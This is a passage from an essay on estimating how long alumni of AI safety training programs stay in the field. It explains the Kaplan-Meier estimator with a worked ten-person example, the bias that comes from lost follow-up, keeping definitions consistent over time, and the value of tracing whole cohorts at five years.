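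A fixed list also lets the program record, at the start, what N(t) depends on: whether each applicant already works in the field, what they plan to do if rejected, and when they expect to enter. These answers are more reliable before the program than after it. Tracking narrowly rejected applicants in the same way would provide a further check.

### Using incomplete follow-up

Fixed cohorts provide little data on five-year retention, because a program with annual cohorts has only a few that are old enough. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, also uses data from newer cohorts. Like Donaldson's analysis of teachers, it calculates a separate rate for each year from everyone observed during that year. It then multiplies together the yearly shares of people who stayed.

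Suppose ten alumni all entered safety work but finished the program at different times. One left the field at the end of the first year, two at the end of the second, one at the end of the third and one at the end of the fourth. The other five are still in the field, and the program has followed one of them for one year, one for two years, two for three years and one for four years.

| Year | People observed during the year | Left at the end of it | Share who stayed | Estimated retention |
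|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 of 10 = 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 of 8 = 75% | 0.90 × 0.75 = 68% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 of 5 = 80% | 0.675 × 0.80 = 54% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 = 50% | 0.54 × 0.50 = 27% |

Only eight people can be observed in the second year, because one has left the field and another finished the program just a year ago. The recent alumnus counts as having stayed through the first year and is then excluded from the calculation, so the program doesn't have to guess what they will do next.

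The simpler methods have different flaws. Half of the ten people are in the field now, but that 50% combines people followed for anywhere from one to four years. Leaving out the two people whose follow-up was too short gives a three-year rate of 4 out of 8, or 50%. Counting both as leavers gives 40%, and counting both as stayers gives 60%, compared with 54% from the estimator.

The last column adds up to an estimated total of about 2.4 researcher-years per person over four years, which is the sum of R(t) in the impact formula. Ten people are far too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the three-year rate runs from about 20% to 88%, and the four-year figure depends on only two people. A program with several hundred alumni would get much narrower intervals for the early years but would still have few people at the longest follow-up times.

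The method also works only if the people with short follow-up are similar to the rest. Newer cohorts may differ because a program has grown, become more selective or begun paying for longer extensions. In that case, separate curves for early and late cohorts would be safer.

Losing touch with people is a more serious problem, because the estimator can account for people who finished recently but not for people who stopped replying because they left the field. Suppose the person followed for two years had finished the program long ago but stopped replying, and had left the field a year later. Six people would then have been at risk in the third year and two would have left, so the three-year estimate would fall from 54% to 45%.

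The Kaplan-Meier curve also treats a person's first exit as final and starts when they enter the field. To allow for returns and late entry, a program could also publish the share of each cohort working in the field at each point after it ends. If that share is well above the curve, many people are probably returning or entering late.

### Rules written in advance

Borderline cases can change a retention rate substantially, as in the example of the six hypothetical alumni. Program staff who classify these cases may unintentionally lean towards counting them as successes. Writing the rules down before looking anyone up removes much of their discretion. Two people can then classify every alumnus separately and publish how often they disagreed.

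The definition of working in the field also has to stay the same over time. Suppose 80 of a program's 100 alumni work on alignment in year 1. By year 3 only 70 do, but the program has widened its definition to include AI security, where ten other alumni now work. It would report 80% in both years. A program may have good reasons to widen its definition as the field changes, and it can apply both the old and new definitions to every year and publish two curves.

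A program could record how many months of safety work each person on a short grant did during the year, instead of their status on one day. Someone who had a four-month grant and then spent eight months looking for work would count as a third of a researcher-year.

### Tracing everyone at five years

Each additional year of follow-up narrows the range of possible totals. Suppose the true exit rate is 20% a year, and a program assumes only that the rate after its follow-up ends will be between zero and 20%. The table shows what the program could conclude about the ten-year total after different lengths of follow-up.

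| Followed until | Retention rate found | Lowest ten-year total | Highest ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80% | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| Year 2 | 64% | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Year 3 | 51% | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Year 5 | 33% | 3.6 | 4.3 |

After one year, the highest possible total is more than twice the lowest. After five years, it is only about 20% higher.

A later count also makes it easier to tell slow exits from fast ones. With a 5% exit rate, 76% of alumni would be in the field in year 2, compared with 64% at a 20% exit rate. Among 100 alumni, chance could move either figure by about nine percentage points, so the two rates are hard to tell apart. By year 5 the figures are 65% and 33%, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

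Five years is long enough for people to change their names, email addresses and countries, so finding them takes work. The program can ask participants at the start for a permanent address, permission to look them up, and the name of someone who will know where they are. It can then search public records, and call or write to anyone whose status remains unclear. Without manual searching, the Centre for Effective Altruism's check on staff of effective altruism organisations would have greatly overstated how many had left.

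Tracing one small cohort completely is better than sending a survey to everyone. If a program finds 55 of 60 alumni, the five missing people can change the retention rate by at most about eight percentage points. In the 2024 MATS survey, nonrespondents could change it by up to 54 points.

Some cohorts are already old enough for a five-year follow-up, which helps anyone who expects AI to transform research by 2028 and may see no point in waiting five years for new data. The 168 participants in EA Cambridge's summer 2021 course finished about five years ago. The fourth and fifth AI Safety Camps took place in 2020 and 2021, and Arb already has a list of their participants.
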